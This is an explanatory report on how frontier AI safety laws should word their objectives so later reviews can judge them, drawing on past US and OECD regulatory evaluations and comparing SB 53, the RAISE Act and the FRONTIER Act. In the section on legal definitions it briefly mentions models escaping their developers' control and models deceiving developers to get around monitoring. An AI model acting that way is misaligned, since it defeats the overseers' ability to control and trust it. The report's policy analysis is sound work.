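# How AI safety laws should state objectives so their success can be judged

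## What does it take to judge whether a safety law has worked?

AI safety laws aim to reduce the harm artificial intelligence can do. Some deal with catastrophic risk, the risk of very large harm, such as an attack planned with a model's help that kills many people. These laws mostly put duties on frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general AI models. The laws are new, but eventually someone will have to judge whether they worked, perhaps a legislature deciding on renewal or an auditor checking on a regulator. This kind of evaluation, made after a rule has taken effect, is called a retrospective review. The conclusions it can reach depend a good deal on how the law stated its purpose.

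Governments often don't check whether even ordinary rules have worked. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reported in 2023 that 21 of its 38 members do not check whether regulations achieve their objectives when evaluating existing ones.

### Objective, duty and indicator

People often confuse a law's objective, duties and indicators when they discuss what it has done. The objective is the law's stated or plainly implied aim. The duties are what it requires companies or individuals to do. The indicators are what a regulator measures and reports to show progress. The objective of a seat-belt law is fewer road deaths, and the duty is to wear a belt. The transport ministry may report the share of drivers wearing one, the fines issued by police, or the deaths per billion kilometres driven, but only the death rate measures the objective.

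An AI law's objective might be to lower the risk of catastrophe. The law might impose a duty on companies to notify the regulator of serious incidents, with the number of notifications as the indicator. If that number doubles in a year, models may have become more dangerous, companies may have become more candid, or people may be using AI more. A minister who presents the increase as proof that the law has succeeded or failed is treating the indicator as if it were the objective.

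Legislatures are partly to blame for such confusion. In a framework for evaluating regulatory tools, the OECD (2004) noted that the objectives of public programmes are often "multiple, vague, hidden, evolving and even conflicting", which makes it hard to choose criteria for an evaluation. The evaluator then has to define success years after the vote, when everyone with a stake in the definition already knows roughly what happened.

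### Activity, behaviour and outcomes

Cary Coglianese, a professor of law at the University of Pennsylvania, separates three levels at which one can measure regulation. They follow the path by which a rule is supposed to take effect. The Penn Program on Regulation's *Listening · Learning · Leading*, his 2015 report on what makes a regulator excellent, draws that path as a chain of boxes. It begins with the regulator's own activity: its budget and staff, the rules it writes, the inspections it carries out. This activity should change the behaviour of the companies under regulation, and their behaviour should in turn change outcomes in the world, such as pollution or accidents. (The report also counts public trust as an outcome.)

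For an AI law, activity would include the guidance a regulator publishes and the penalties it imposes. Behaviour would include how thoroughly developers test a model before release and how well they guard it against theft. The outcome is the harm itself, or the chance of it. A law can produce activity without changing behaviour if developers ignore good guidance. It can also change behaviour without reducing harm if developers follow a rule that has no bearing on how catastrophes happen.

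Coglianese advises evaluators to measure as close to the outcome as possible. In The Regulatory Review in 2012, he told them to concentrate on the "ultimate problem or concern" behind a regulation. His *Defining and Assessing Regulatory Excellence* (2015) explains that a regulator's qualities and actions matter because of their effect on outcomes. For example, an enforcement drive may well increase the number of enforcement actions, but the evaluator wants to know whether pollution fell (Bennear and Coglianese, *Evaluating Environmental Policies*, 2004). Regulators can measure their own activity more easily than outcomes, and the Penn Program on Regulation illustrates the danger with the story of a drunk who drops his keys in a dark car park and searches under the lamppost because the light is better there.

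Outcome measures also have a weakness, which the same report acknowledges. A regulator's results depend partly on the companies it oversees, so it could score well on every measure of its own conduct and the industry could still suffer the disaster the regulator was meant to prevent. The report therefore also recommends measures that are closely connected to the regulator and that other people's actions do not distort. It is hard to meet this standard while measuring the outcomes everyone cares about, such as deaths, because they depend on a great deal besides the regulator. The regulator fully controls the number of inspections it carries out, but that number may reveal little about safety.

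Sometimes nobody can measure the outcome at all. Bennear and Coglianese discuss programmes that aim to protect people from toxic chemicals. The effect on health depends on geography, how much of a substance each person takes in, age and previous illness, so an evaluator may have to settle for a proxy, such as the quantity of chemicals that factories emit. The value of a proxy depends on how closely it is linked to the harm. Toxicologists can study that link for chemicals, but claims about how a proxy relates to a catastrophe that has not yet happened rest mostly on argument.

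### Attainment and causation

Even with a good measure of the outcome, a reviewer has to ask separately whether the outcome reached the level set in the law and whether the law caused the change.

A country can miss a safety law's target even though the law worked, or meet it for unrelated reasons. Suppose a mining law aims to cut deaths in a country's mines from 100 a year to 50 within ten years. If deaths fall to 40 only because the price of coal collapsed and most of the mines closed, the country has met the target, but the law had nothing to do with it. Suppose instead that mining grows by two-fifths, so that about 140 people a year would have died without the law. If 70 die, the country has missed the target, although the law has halved the number of deaths there would otherwise have been.

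Air pollution in the United States shows that a problem can shrink under a rule that did little to reduce it. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency labelled counties that failed the national standard for sulphur dioxide as "non-attainment" areas and regulated their polluters more strictly. Sulphur dioxide then fell faster in those counties than elsewhere. The economist Michael Greenstone examined nearly twenty years of data and adjusted for income, employment, population and other differences between counties. As Bennear and Coglianese recount, he found that the stricter regulation accounted for only a small part of the fall, and its effect was generally too small to distinguish from chance. An official who looked only at the pollution figures would have overestimated the effect of the stricter rules. Greenstone's result applies only to the extra rules for non-attainment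 counties, not to the Act as a whole.

Bennear and Coglianese define a programme's effect as the change in outcomes that would not have happened without it. To observe the effect of a pollution rule directly, a researcher would have to record a county's pollution under the rule, then go back in time and run the same years without it. Researchers can only estimate what would have happened without a law, known as the counterfactual. Ideally they do this by assigning the rule at random, but more often they use statistical comparisons with people or places the rule doesn't cover. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) describes an OECD scheme for tracking inputs, processes, outputs and outcomes, and notes that a government could measure all of them and still not know what caused what.

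Malcolm Sparrow has written that regulators "should not feel obligated to prove causality". Coglianese, who quotes him, grants that nobody can run a causal study on every measure, and thinks the practical question is which measures to test and how often. Sparrow's position makes most sense for an agency with a long list of hazards, which can reasonably move on once a hazard has shrunk. It makes much less sense for a legislature deciding whether to keep, copy or repeal a law. The Penn Program on Regulation argues that only a causal evaluation can determine whether regulation is working, and that a regulator who never attempts one may be spending heavily to achieve little or nothing.

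Weighing a law's benefits against its costs requires an estimate of what the law changed, because benefits that would have arisen anyway should not be credited to it. In his 2012 article for The Regulatory Review, Coglianese generally preferred to judge a rule by its net benefits, meaning all its good effects minus all its bad ones. Where no one can put a price on the benefits, he would use the cost of each unit of improvement, and failing that, the impact alone. All three measures depend on estimating what the law changed. That estimate can also count in a law's favour. Coglianese (2013), in *Review of Draft 2013 Report to Congress*, objected when the White House budget office treated retrospective review mainly as a way to lighten burdens, since a review that finds a rule successful is a reason to extend it.

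### One clause written three ways

The wording of an objective determines how much a later reviewer has to find out. Suppose a law on AI-enabled catastrophes defines them as events that kill at least 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage, and in which an AI system plays a material part. Several US laws and bills use similar thresholds. The drafters are considering three versions of the main clause.

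One is an absolute risk target, which caps the probability of a stated harm over a stated period:

> The purpose of this Act is to keep the probability of an AI-enabled catastrophe at or below one in a thousand in every calendar year.

Another is a relative improvement goal, which promises to make something safer than a named baseline, usually by a stated amount:

> The purpose of this Act is to halve, within ten years, the annual probability of an AI-enabled catastrophe from its level in the year before the Act took effect.

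The remaining version is a process mandate, which requires certain activities without requiring a safety result:

> Every frontier developer shall assess each year the risk that its models will cause or enable a catastrophe, and shall report the assessment to the regulator.

Strictly speaking, the process mandate is a duty used in place of an objective. A legislature could combine the versions, with a cap as the aim and yearly assessments as the means. The choice between a cap and an improvement goal also comes up when people grade regulators. Coglianese asks whether an excellent regulator must meet an absolute threshold or whether improvement over time is enough, and leaves the question open.

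To judge after ten years whether the cap was met, a reviewer needs to know the probability of a catastrophe in each of those years, but not what the risk was before the Act. That probability cannot be measured directly, and the number of catastrophes is a poor substitute. If the annual risk had been exactly the permitted one in a thousand throughout, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 99 per cent. If the risk had been ten times higher, the chance would still be about 90 per cent, so the reviewer should expect to see no catastrophes in either case.

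To judge the improvement goal, a reviewer needs two probabilities, one from before the Act and one from the end of the ten years, estimated by the same method and with the same definition of a catastrophe. Someone must have recorded the earlier probability at the time, or kept the data needed to reconstruct it. In one respect this goal is easier to judge than the cap, because if some measurable quantity rises and falls in proportion to the risk, the reviewer can establish that the risk has halved without knowing how large it was.

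Growth in the use of AI complicates the comparison. Suppose people use ten times as much AI as they did before the Act, and each use is a fifth as dangerous. The total risk has then doubled. The clause above refers to total risk, so the law has failed by its own standard, although it would have been a large success under a clause about risk per use. The choice of baseline matters as much. If the drafters had promised to halve the risk "compared with what it would have been without this Act", whether the law met its target and whether it caused the reduction would have become the same question, which the reviewer could have answered only by estimating what the risk would have been without the Act.

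To check whether companies complied with the process mandate, a reviewer needs a list of the frontier developers in each year and their reports. The reviewer doesn't have to estimate any probabilities. Bennear and Coglianese classify rules that require companies to plan as management-based, one of several regulatory designs they distinguish.

How much a review of such a rule can establish depends on how demanding a test the reviewer applies. The OECD's 2004 framework describes three tests. They were designed for procedures such as the impact assessments that ministries carry out before they regulate, which are similar enough to a developer's risk assessment that the same tests can be used. A compliance test checks whether the required steps took place. A performance test measures the quality of the analysis, for instance whether its predictions came true. A function test examines whether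 the analysis led to better decisions and results. Compliance is the easiest to check, but the OECD warns that officials can comply to a high degree without much effect on the final result. A reviewer with a complete folder of AI risk reports could finish the compliance test in a few weeks. To judge whether catastrophes had become less likely, the reviewer would need a standard that the clause does not contain.

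### Rare outcomes and unseen alternatives

Greenstone had two advantages that a reviewer of an AI catastrophe law will lack. Monitoring stations recorded sulphur dioxide year after year, so he had an outcome to study, and only some counties faced the stricter rules.

AI catastrophes will hopefully be rare enough that a whole review period may pass without one. Even if one happened, it would not settle whether the law had failed. The Penn Program on Regulation observes that industrial accidents will occasionally happen even under the best regulatory system. Similarly, a cap of one in a thousand on the yearly probability of a catastrophe can be met in a year when one occurs, as long as the probability was within the cap.

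Estimating what would have happened without the law is also harder for AI than it was for air pollution. A national law can apply to every frontier developer in its market at once, which may leave none there for comparison. There are also few such developers, and their models change so quickly that last year's are an unreliable guide to what this year's would have been like without the law.

Solving one of these problems would not solve the other. A reviewer who could measure this year's risk perfectly would still not know what the risk would have been without the law. Comparing the country with an identical one that had no such law would probably not show whether the law reduced the risk, because neither country is likely to have had a catastrophe.

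## What have reviews of past regulations found about stated objectives?

Reviewers of ordinary safety and environmental rules have seldom been able to say whether a rule achieved its objective, often because nobody had written down the expected result or arranged to collect the data before the rule took effect. They have had this difficulty even though they often have a steady record of harm and a comparison group that the rule didn't cover, both of which reviewers of an AI catastrophe law will lack.

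### Decades of orders to look back

Every US president from Jimmy Carter to Barack Obama had federal agencies conduct some form of review of their existing rules. Joseph Aldy traced these efforts in *Learning from Experience* (2014), written for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure. Carter's 1978 order listed criteria for choosing which rules to review, including complaints, burdens, unclear language, overlap with other rules and changes in technology. The criterion closest to whether a rule had worked was "the continued need for the regulation".

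Carter required the head of an agency to confirm, before approving a significant new rule, that there was a plan for evaluating its results. This requirement would have helped later reviewers. According to Jerry Ellig's *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2016), later presidents dropped it from their orders.

Reviews of past regulations were mostly meant to find things for agencies to change or remove. In 1992 George H. W. Bush gave agencies 90 days to eliminate unnecessary burdens, and some of them later told researchers that this was too short for a thorough review of significant rules. Under Bill Clinton, a White House programme claimed that agencies had cut 16,000 pages of regulations and identified $28 billion a year in reduced burdens. The economist Randall Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, points out that the programme never explained what standards,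 if any, the agencies had used to estimate the savings. He adds that some of the deleted rules may already have been obsolete.

In a later drive, begun in 2004, the White House budget office chose 76 priority reforms and counted 69 of them as complete by January 2009. The Mercatus Center's *Perspectives on Retrospective Review and Analysis* notes that the list included 16 reports, at least two of which recommended no change to existing rules, and an "internal issue paper".

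In 2011 Obama told agencies to look for rules that were "outmoded, ineffective, insufficient, or excessively burdensome". They planned more than 650 reviews and finished over a third within two years. More than nine in ten of the finished reviews led to amendments, but Aldy found that the vast majority of the agencies' progress reports contained no formal estimate of what a rule had cost or achieved. Agencies had 120 days to submit preliminary plans and later had to report every six months, which encouraged them to pick easy fixes, such as simpler paperwork, or changes already under way. Of 25 final rules Aldy examined that agencies had listed as products of their reviews, only 14 mentioned the review.

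### Rules without a plan for their own evaluation

Obama's head of regulatory review, Cass Sunstein, also asked agencies to write new rules in ways that would make them easier to evaluate later. To check whether they did, Aldy examined the 134 major rules, roughly those with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year, in the budget office's 2013 and 2014 reports to Congress. Of these, 46 mainly transferred money from one group to another and 39 came from independent agencies. None included a plan for its own later review.

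*Learning from Experience* (Sofie Miller, 2015) describes a more detailed check, in which staff at the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center read 22 significant rules that agencies proposed in 2014. None had a review plan, so the staff also looked for five things that would help a reviewer assess a rule without one.

| What the staff looked for | Share of the 22 rules that had it |
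|---|---|
| A clearly identified problem | 64% |
| Measures of success | 36% |
| Provision for collecting data, or use of existing data | 23% |
| A way to link the rule to its results | 0% |
| A timeframe for review | 0% |

No agency gave a clear list of measures for judging success, so Miller marked leniently and gave credit for quantified forecasts, such as the transport department's projection that electronic logbooks for truck drivers would save 20 to 24 lives a year.

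Even when an agency named a problem, its rule did not always address that problem. The Department of Energy justified many of its efficiency standards by saying that buyers lacked information about energy savings, but the standards took products off the market and gave buyers no information. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on greenhouse gases from new power plants while assuming that nobody would build a new coal plant even without the limits. On that assumption, the rule would change nothing, and a reviewer could not credit it with any later drop in emissions from coal.

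Researchers at the Mercatus Center, part of George Mason University, scored the analysis behind a larger sample of proposed rules. Ellig reports that 108 rules from 2008 to 2012 averaged 2.8 out of 10 for how well they provided for later review, and that only one had a reasonably complete framework. Most had material to build one, either because the analysis could have supplied goals and measures or because the agency already had useful data. Across 130 rules proposed up to 2013, agencies explained the outcomes they wanted reasonably well in 99 cases, but gave reasonably thorough evidence that the rule would produce those outcomes in only 29.

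These counts cover only what agencies wrote down when they made the rules. An agency can still review a rule that came without a plan, and the US road safety agency regularly does.

### Objectives in Europe and the OECD

The same problem is common outside the United States. *Regulating for effectiveness*, a chapter of the OECD's 2025 *Regulatory Policy Outlook*, reports the results of a 2024 survey of member governments. Fewer than half require officials who draft regulations to include indicators of progress towards a rule's immediate goals, and only about a quarter require indicators for its long-term goals. An AI safety law meant to prevent a catastrophe has a long-term goal, the kind for which fewer governments require indicators.

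The survey measures requirements, which may differ from practice. Poland's standard form for impact assessments requires officials to name a date and measures for evaluating the rule, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone will carry out the evaluation. Just under half of members reported an evaluation that had led to a tangible improvement.

A British review of the rules on microchipping dogs shows why it is useful to state objectives separately. The reviewers found that the rules had achieved their primary objective, reuniting more lost dogs with their owners, and had also cut costs for local authorities. They found no evidence that the rules had reduced dog abuse or improved public safety or breeding conditions, which could mean that the rules failed on those points or that nobody had the data to tell. Either way, the government could not use its success with lost dogs to claim that it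 had met the other objectives.

A numerical objective can still be hard to check. The European Union's 2022 vehicle safety rules are meant to prevent 25,000 deaths and 140,000 serious injuries over 16 years. Reviewers will be able to look up how many people died on the roads in that period, but they will have to estimate how many deaths the rules prevented.

### Predictions and results

Many rules come with a forecast of their costs and benefits, which a reviewer can compare with what happened even if the rule has no stated target. In *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared forecast and actual costs for 28 rules. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3.

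It was hard to find even that many. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson searched the literature and spoke to more than 50 experts for an earlier version of the study, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), which covered 25 rules. Some experts believed detailed evidence existed for particular rules, but the researchers could not find it for several of them. They counted a forecast as accurate if the later estimate fell within 25 per cent of it, or within the forecaster's own margin of error.

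Costs were lower than expected partly because the rules had done less than expected. For rules from the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, forecasts of the cost per unit were often accurate, and the errors went in both directions. Forecasts of quantity were worse. In the 1999 version of the study by Harrington and colleagues, regulators had overestimated the reduction in pollution for nine rules and underestimated it for four.

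Some forecasts were wrong because companies did not comply, and others because the forecasters had the wrong baseline. OSHA greatly overestimated how many workers its cotton dust rule would affect. Forecasts for the acid rain provisions of the 1990 Clean Air Act did not account for about two million tons of cuts in sulphur dioxide that would have happened without the Act, partly because of railway deregulation. A reviewer who compared emissions before and after the Act would have credited it with those cuts too.

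More recent work found a similar but weaker pattern. Richard Morgenstern's *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (2018) summarised nine new case studies, whose 34 comparisons between forecasts and results showed a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. According to the breakdown in the Cato Institute's *Presume Much*, regulators had overestimated the benefits of ten of 22 regulations or requirements by at least 25 per cent, underestimated those of six and been relatively accurate about the other six. The researchers had planned to study whole classes of rules to avoid picking out unusual ones, but the data were too poor, so the cases may not be typical.

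One of them shows the value of a specific forecast. Researchers compared pulp and paper mills covered by an EPA rule on toxic releases with mills outside it. Chloroform fell almost exactly as much as the EPA had predicted. Benzene and other volatile organic compounds fell by about half the predicted amount, and particulate pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers could judge each prediction because the EPA had made a separate one for each type of pollution.

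### Why researchers check benefits less often

Lutter reviewed the studies that the White House budget office had cited as evidence about the benefits and costs of past rules. He found only five rules for which anyone had later estimated both the costs and a good proxy for the benefits, such as the harm to health the rule had prevented. All five came from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

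The other studies usually did not measure outcomes that mattered to people. Studies of pesticide bans estimated the cost per acre of doing without the chemical, but not the effect on anyone's health. For vehicle emissions, regulators had issued so many rules on the same pollutants in the same period that isolating the effect of any one rule was probably impossible.

Costs can also be hard to find. Morgenstern notes that companies often keep them confidential, although a market in pollution permits produces a public price. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined studies of 13 significant EPA rules and found that most covered how companies had complied, but only some gave information about parts of the cost per unit. Benefits are still harder to measure, because a company knows what it paid for a filter but nobody has a record of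 who would have fallen ill without it.

It remains unresolved whether agencies tend to overestimate the benefits of rules relative to their costs. In 2005 the budget office looked at 47 rules and concluded that they do. The following year Winston Harrington, one of the economists behind the cost study, revised and enlarged the sample and found no such bias. Lutter's check suggests that neither side had the evidence it needed, because nobody had measured the benefits of most of these rules after they took effect.

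### Who should do the reviewing

Harrington and colleagues observed in 1999 that agencies had neither a legal mandate nor a bureaucratic incentive to check their own work, and that the results might embarrass them. Independent researchers had done most of the detailed studies. Lutter, in a working paper for the Mercatus Center, concluded that key agencies appeared unable to analyse their own rules properly. He also accused the EPA of presenting routine rulemaking as the product of retrospective review. Aldy replied that much of the EPA's routine work consists of updating old rules, which necessarily involves some thought about how they have performed.

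NHTSA reviews its own rules and has the best record of any US agency, which is evidence against taking reviews away from agencies. In 2005, the budget office compared NHTSA's cost forecasts with later estimates and found that three were too high, two too low and three accurate. Lutter attributes much of the gap between NHTSA and the EPA to data, especially the EPA's lack of suitable comparison groups. The law also limits how far the EPA can consider net benefits when it writes rules, which gives it less reason to estimate them afterwards.

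Outside reviewers have biases too. Academics may choose rules that are likely to produce a publishable finding, and their conclusions may vary with their assumptions and funding. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 study used market incentives, although such rules were a tiny fraction of all regulation. Harrington and colleagues suggested that economists take a personal interest in these rules.

As a compromise, Aldy proposes that agencies consider giving the main responsibility for a review to officials who neither wrote nor enforce the rule. That would reduce the conflict of interest and keep the work close to the agency's records. It seems sensible, but it can't make up for data that nobody collected. Missing data prevented the researchers in Morgenstern's project from studying whole classes of rules, even though they were independent of the agencies.

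### Is review a way to deregulate?

Some of the history supports the suspicion that reviewing past regulations is a way to deregulate. Ronald Reagan gave part of the reviewing to a Task Force on Regulatory Relief, and George H. W. Bush combined his 1992 review with a freeze on new rules. Under Barack Obama, agencies advertised the savings from their reviews, such as $5 billion over five years from lighter requirements on hospitals.

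Aldy replies that a review can also show that a rule is too weak. His example is the sulphur dioxide trading programme, which Congress created in 1990 because it was worried about acid rain damaging lakes and forests. The ecological benefits may have been smaller than the cost of compliance, but later research found benefits to human health worth about 100 times that cost. Neither Congress nor the EPA had considered these health benefits when designing the programme, and they made a good case for a tighter limit on emissions. A reviewer who looked only at the programme's original objective would have missed nearly all of its value and might have recommended scrapping it.

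Obama's order allowed for this kind of finding, since it told agencies to look for "insufficient" rules and let them expand rules as well as repeal them. But a reviewer who knows what a rule costs companies, and not what harm it has prevented, can only show that changing the rule would save money. A law against AI catastrophes would be especially prone to this problem, because developers would pay to comply every year and the benefit would be a disaster that did not happen.

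### What made a rule reviewable

Existing data on the harm was the biggest help in evaluating a rule. In Miller's check, the US transport department did better on data than other departments, mainly because it already kept databases of vehicle collisions and airline delays. It could use those records to evaluate a new rule without asking anyone for more information. The outcomes it aimed for were also easier to measure than those of most other agencies. Independent agencies, including financial regulators, did worst.

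Reviewers also did better when a rule applied to some organisations but not to otherwise similar ones. Under a 1996 US law, water suppliers that served more than a certain number of people had to send every customer a summary of any violations of drinking water standards. Smaller suppliers only had to post the information in a public place, such as a library. Researchers compared suppliers just above and just below the threshold and found that violations fell among those that had to write to their customers. As Aldy points out, legislators seldom draw such lines to help researchers, so evaluators usually have to hope that a statute happens to contain one.

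Reviewers also needed data that went back far enough. Miller warns that ten years after a rule takes effect, it may be too late to collect what a reviewer needs. US agencies have another reason to start early, since they need the budget office's approval to collect information from ten or more members of the public. The OECD's *Regulatory Performance* (2004) called it a paradox that more evaluation of policies after they take effect puts more pressure on the people who design them beforehand.

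At least one agency considered how to evaluate its rules before adopting them. When the US regulator of pipelines and hazardous materials proposed new rules for trains carrying dangerous cargo in 2014, it asked the public what data would be useful for evaluating them later, but it did not commit to collecting any.

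## What do current AI safety laws and bills say they are for?

California and New York have passed frontier AI laws whose stated aim is transparency. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, goes further by describing how safe a model should be, but it doesn't quantify that standard. None of the three sets a maximum probability of catastrophe or a numerical target for reducing it.

### Transparency as a purpose

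Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the country's first frontier AI safety law and a milder successor to a 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed.

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, opens with findings that end by stating the legislature's intent to make frontier AI more transparent. The legislature added that safety would also depend partly on how careful developers were. If a model contributed to a catastrophe in 2028, the text would support both defenders and critics of the law. A defender could reply that the law had produced the information it promised and that the developer had been careless. A critic could point to an earlier finding, which describes catastrophic risk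 from frontier AI as something "this act aims to address".

The duties fit the narrower aim. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how they decide whether a model is dangerous, how they protect it from theft and how they respond to incidents. The companies set the danger thresholds themselves. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of risks from their own internal use of the models.

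A reviewer could judge transparency fairly well, because published documents are easy to collect and compare. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, although not every developer reported enough or did so consistently. A reviewer could check whether later frameworks reveal more than those from 2025. It would be harder to credit SB 53 with any improvement, since the leading companies had started publishing without it.

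New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated rewrite of it on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official code (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The rewritten bill's findings largely copy California's, including the statement of intent, but omit the line about aiming to address catastrophic risk (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). A New York reviewer would therefore have even less basis than a California one for judging the law against a promise of safety.

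Illinois has a related statute, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws.

### Numbers for the size of the harm only

The two state laws and the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its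 developer or user.

These thresholds specify how large the harm must be but not how likely it must be before the risk counts as "material", so a reviewer cannot tell whether a one-in-a-million chance qualifies. The definition also leaves out harm that accumulates across separate incidents. A hundred incidents that killed ten people each would not count as a catastrophe, despite the thousand deaths.

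Each text also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include some smaller events. In California and New York, theft of a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The bill would count both even if nobody were hurt. All three texts require developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

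| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | More transparency; one finding adds an aim to address catastrophic risk | More transparency | None stated |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework | The same | The same, plus independent verification for the largest developers |
| Data for a reviewer | Frameworks, model reports, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk | The same | The same, plus auditors' reports |
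| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Theft of weights without injury | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |
| First yearly report on incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2028 |
| Who writes it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

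The difference over injuries would matter if federal reporting replaced California's. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting, and Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53. If the switch came after a year or two of California reports, the number of recorded incidents could jump simply because the definition had widened. A reviewer would need to know which federal incidents California would have counted.

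Officials in both states must revisit their state's law every year, but neither state requires them to find out whether it has reduced risk. California's Department of Technology must consider recent evidence and recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which determine whom the law covers. The state's attorney general separately reports on what whistleblowers have disclosed. New York's office must report any changes it recommends to the law and anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could choose to evaluate whether the RAISE Act has reduced risk.

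### The European Union, South Korea and Japan

The European Union's AI Act covers far more than catastrophes, and its purposes are correspondingly broad. Article 1, as adopted in 2024, lists a better-functioning internal market, the uptake of trustworthy AI, a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. These aims can conflict, since a rule that keeps a risky product off the market may protect health but slow uptake. The article gives reviewers no guidance on how to weigh one against the other.

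The Act does have a general review clause. In the 2024 text, Article 112 requires the European Commission to report on its evaluation of the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that Regulation 2026/1744 has since revised the schedule for several of the duties on high-risk systems. This changes how much experience with those duties the Commission can evaluate in 2029.

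The reviewers will depend partly on the incident reports that Article 55 requires from developers of the most capable general models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the scope of this duty is legally uncertain and that developers may be reporting too little. OpenAI, for example, did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems. A small number of reports in 2029 could therefore mean either that little went wrong or that companies read the duty narrowly.

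South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its full title refers to both the development of AI and the creation of "a foundation for trust", and it combines support for industry with binding duties. As Prabhakar and colleagues explain, the Act regulates two kinds of AI separately. It defines "high-impact" AI by its use in areas where it could endanger life, safety or fundamental rights. It defines "high-performance" AI partly by the computing power used to train it, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations as in the American laws. Developers of high-performance AI must take safety measures.

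Japan's AI Promotion Act has been fully in force since 1 September 2025. It provides for national planning and research support, and lets the government request information, issue guidance and publicise misuse, but it sets no fines for companies. Its title refers to promoting the research, development and use of AI, so a reviewer judging the Act by its own purpose might well look at how much AI Japan had built and adopted before looking at accidents.

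### The FRONTIER Act's benefit-risk standard

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as in committee in early September. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will then control both chambers and that their leaders have called for AI legislation, so the sponsors may be able to try again.

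The bill has no findings or statement of purpose. The closest thing to an objective is its definition of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

This is an outcome standard because it concerns how much risk remains after the developer takes precautions. A company could complete every required document and still fail to meet the standard. But the definition sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk, and the permitted amount depends on how useful the model is.

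Suppose that the only catastrophe a model could cause would do $1 trillion of damage, and that an auditor expects the model to bring $50 billion in benefits. If "outweigh" means comparing expected values, the model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 5 per cent. For a model expected to bring $5 billion, the limit is 0.5 per cent, so the test allows the more useful model ten times the risk.

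The standard also compares a model's total expected harm with its total benefits, which can let a developer skip a cheap safeguard. If the first model has a 2 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, its expected harm is $20 billion, well below its benefits. A $100 million safeguard that halved the chance would reduce expected harm by $10 billion, but the model passes without it. Other parts of the bill might fill this gap, since frameworks must explain how the developer incorporates widely accepted best practices, and the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for them.

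The standard also does not limit the total risk from all models. Auditors could approve ten models that each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If those chances were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10 per cent.

### Who has to meet the standard?

The verification duty applies to "very large" developers, meaning those that had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Each must hire an independent verification organisation, a specialised auditor licensed by the Under Secretary. To get a licence, the auditor submits a plan setting out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use. The Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the auditor assesses meet the standard.

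The auditor then reports at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions are sufficient and what the developer should fix. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do, and the auditor has another seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If the auditor concludes that new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, it must report this within seven days.

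An auditor must lose its licence if models it verified "fail to achieve or have failed to achieve" the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the failure occurred because the developer did not carry out that fix. Auditors would therefore have a reason to recommend many fixes, partly to protect themselves, so the number of recommendations would be a poor guide to how dangerous the models were.

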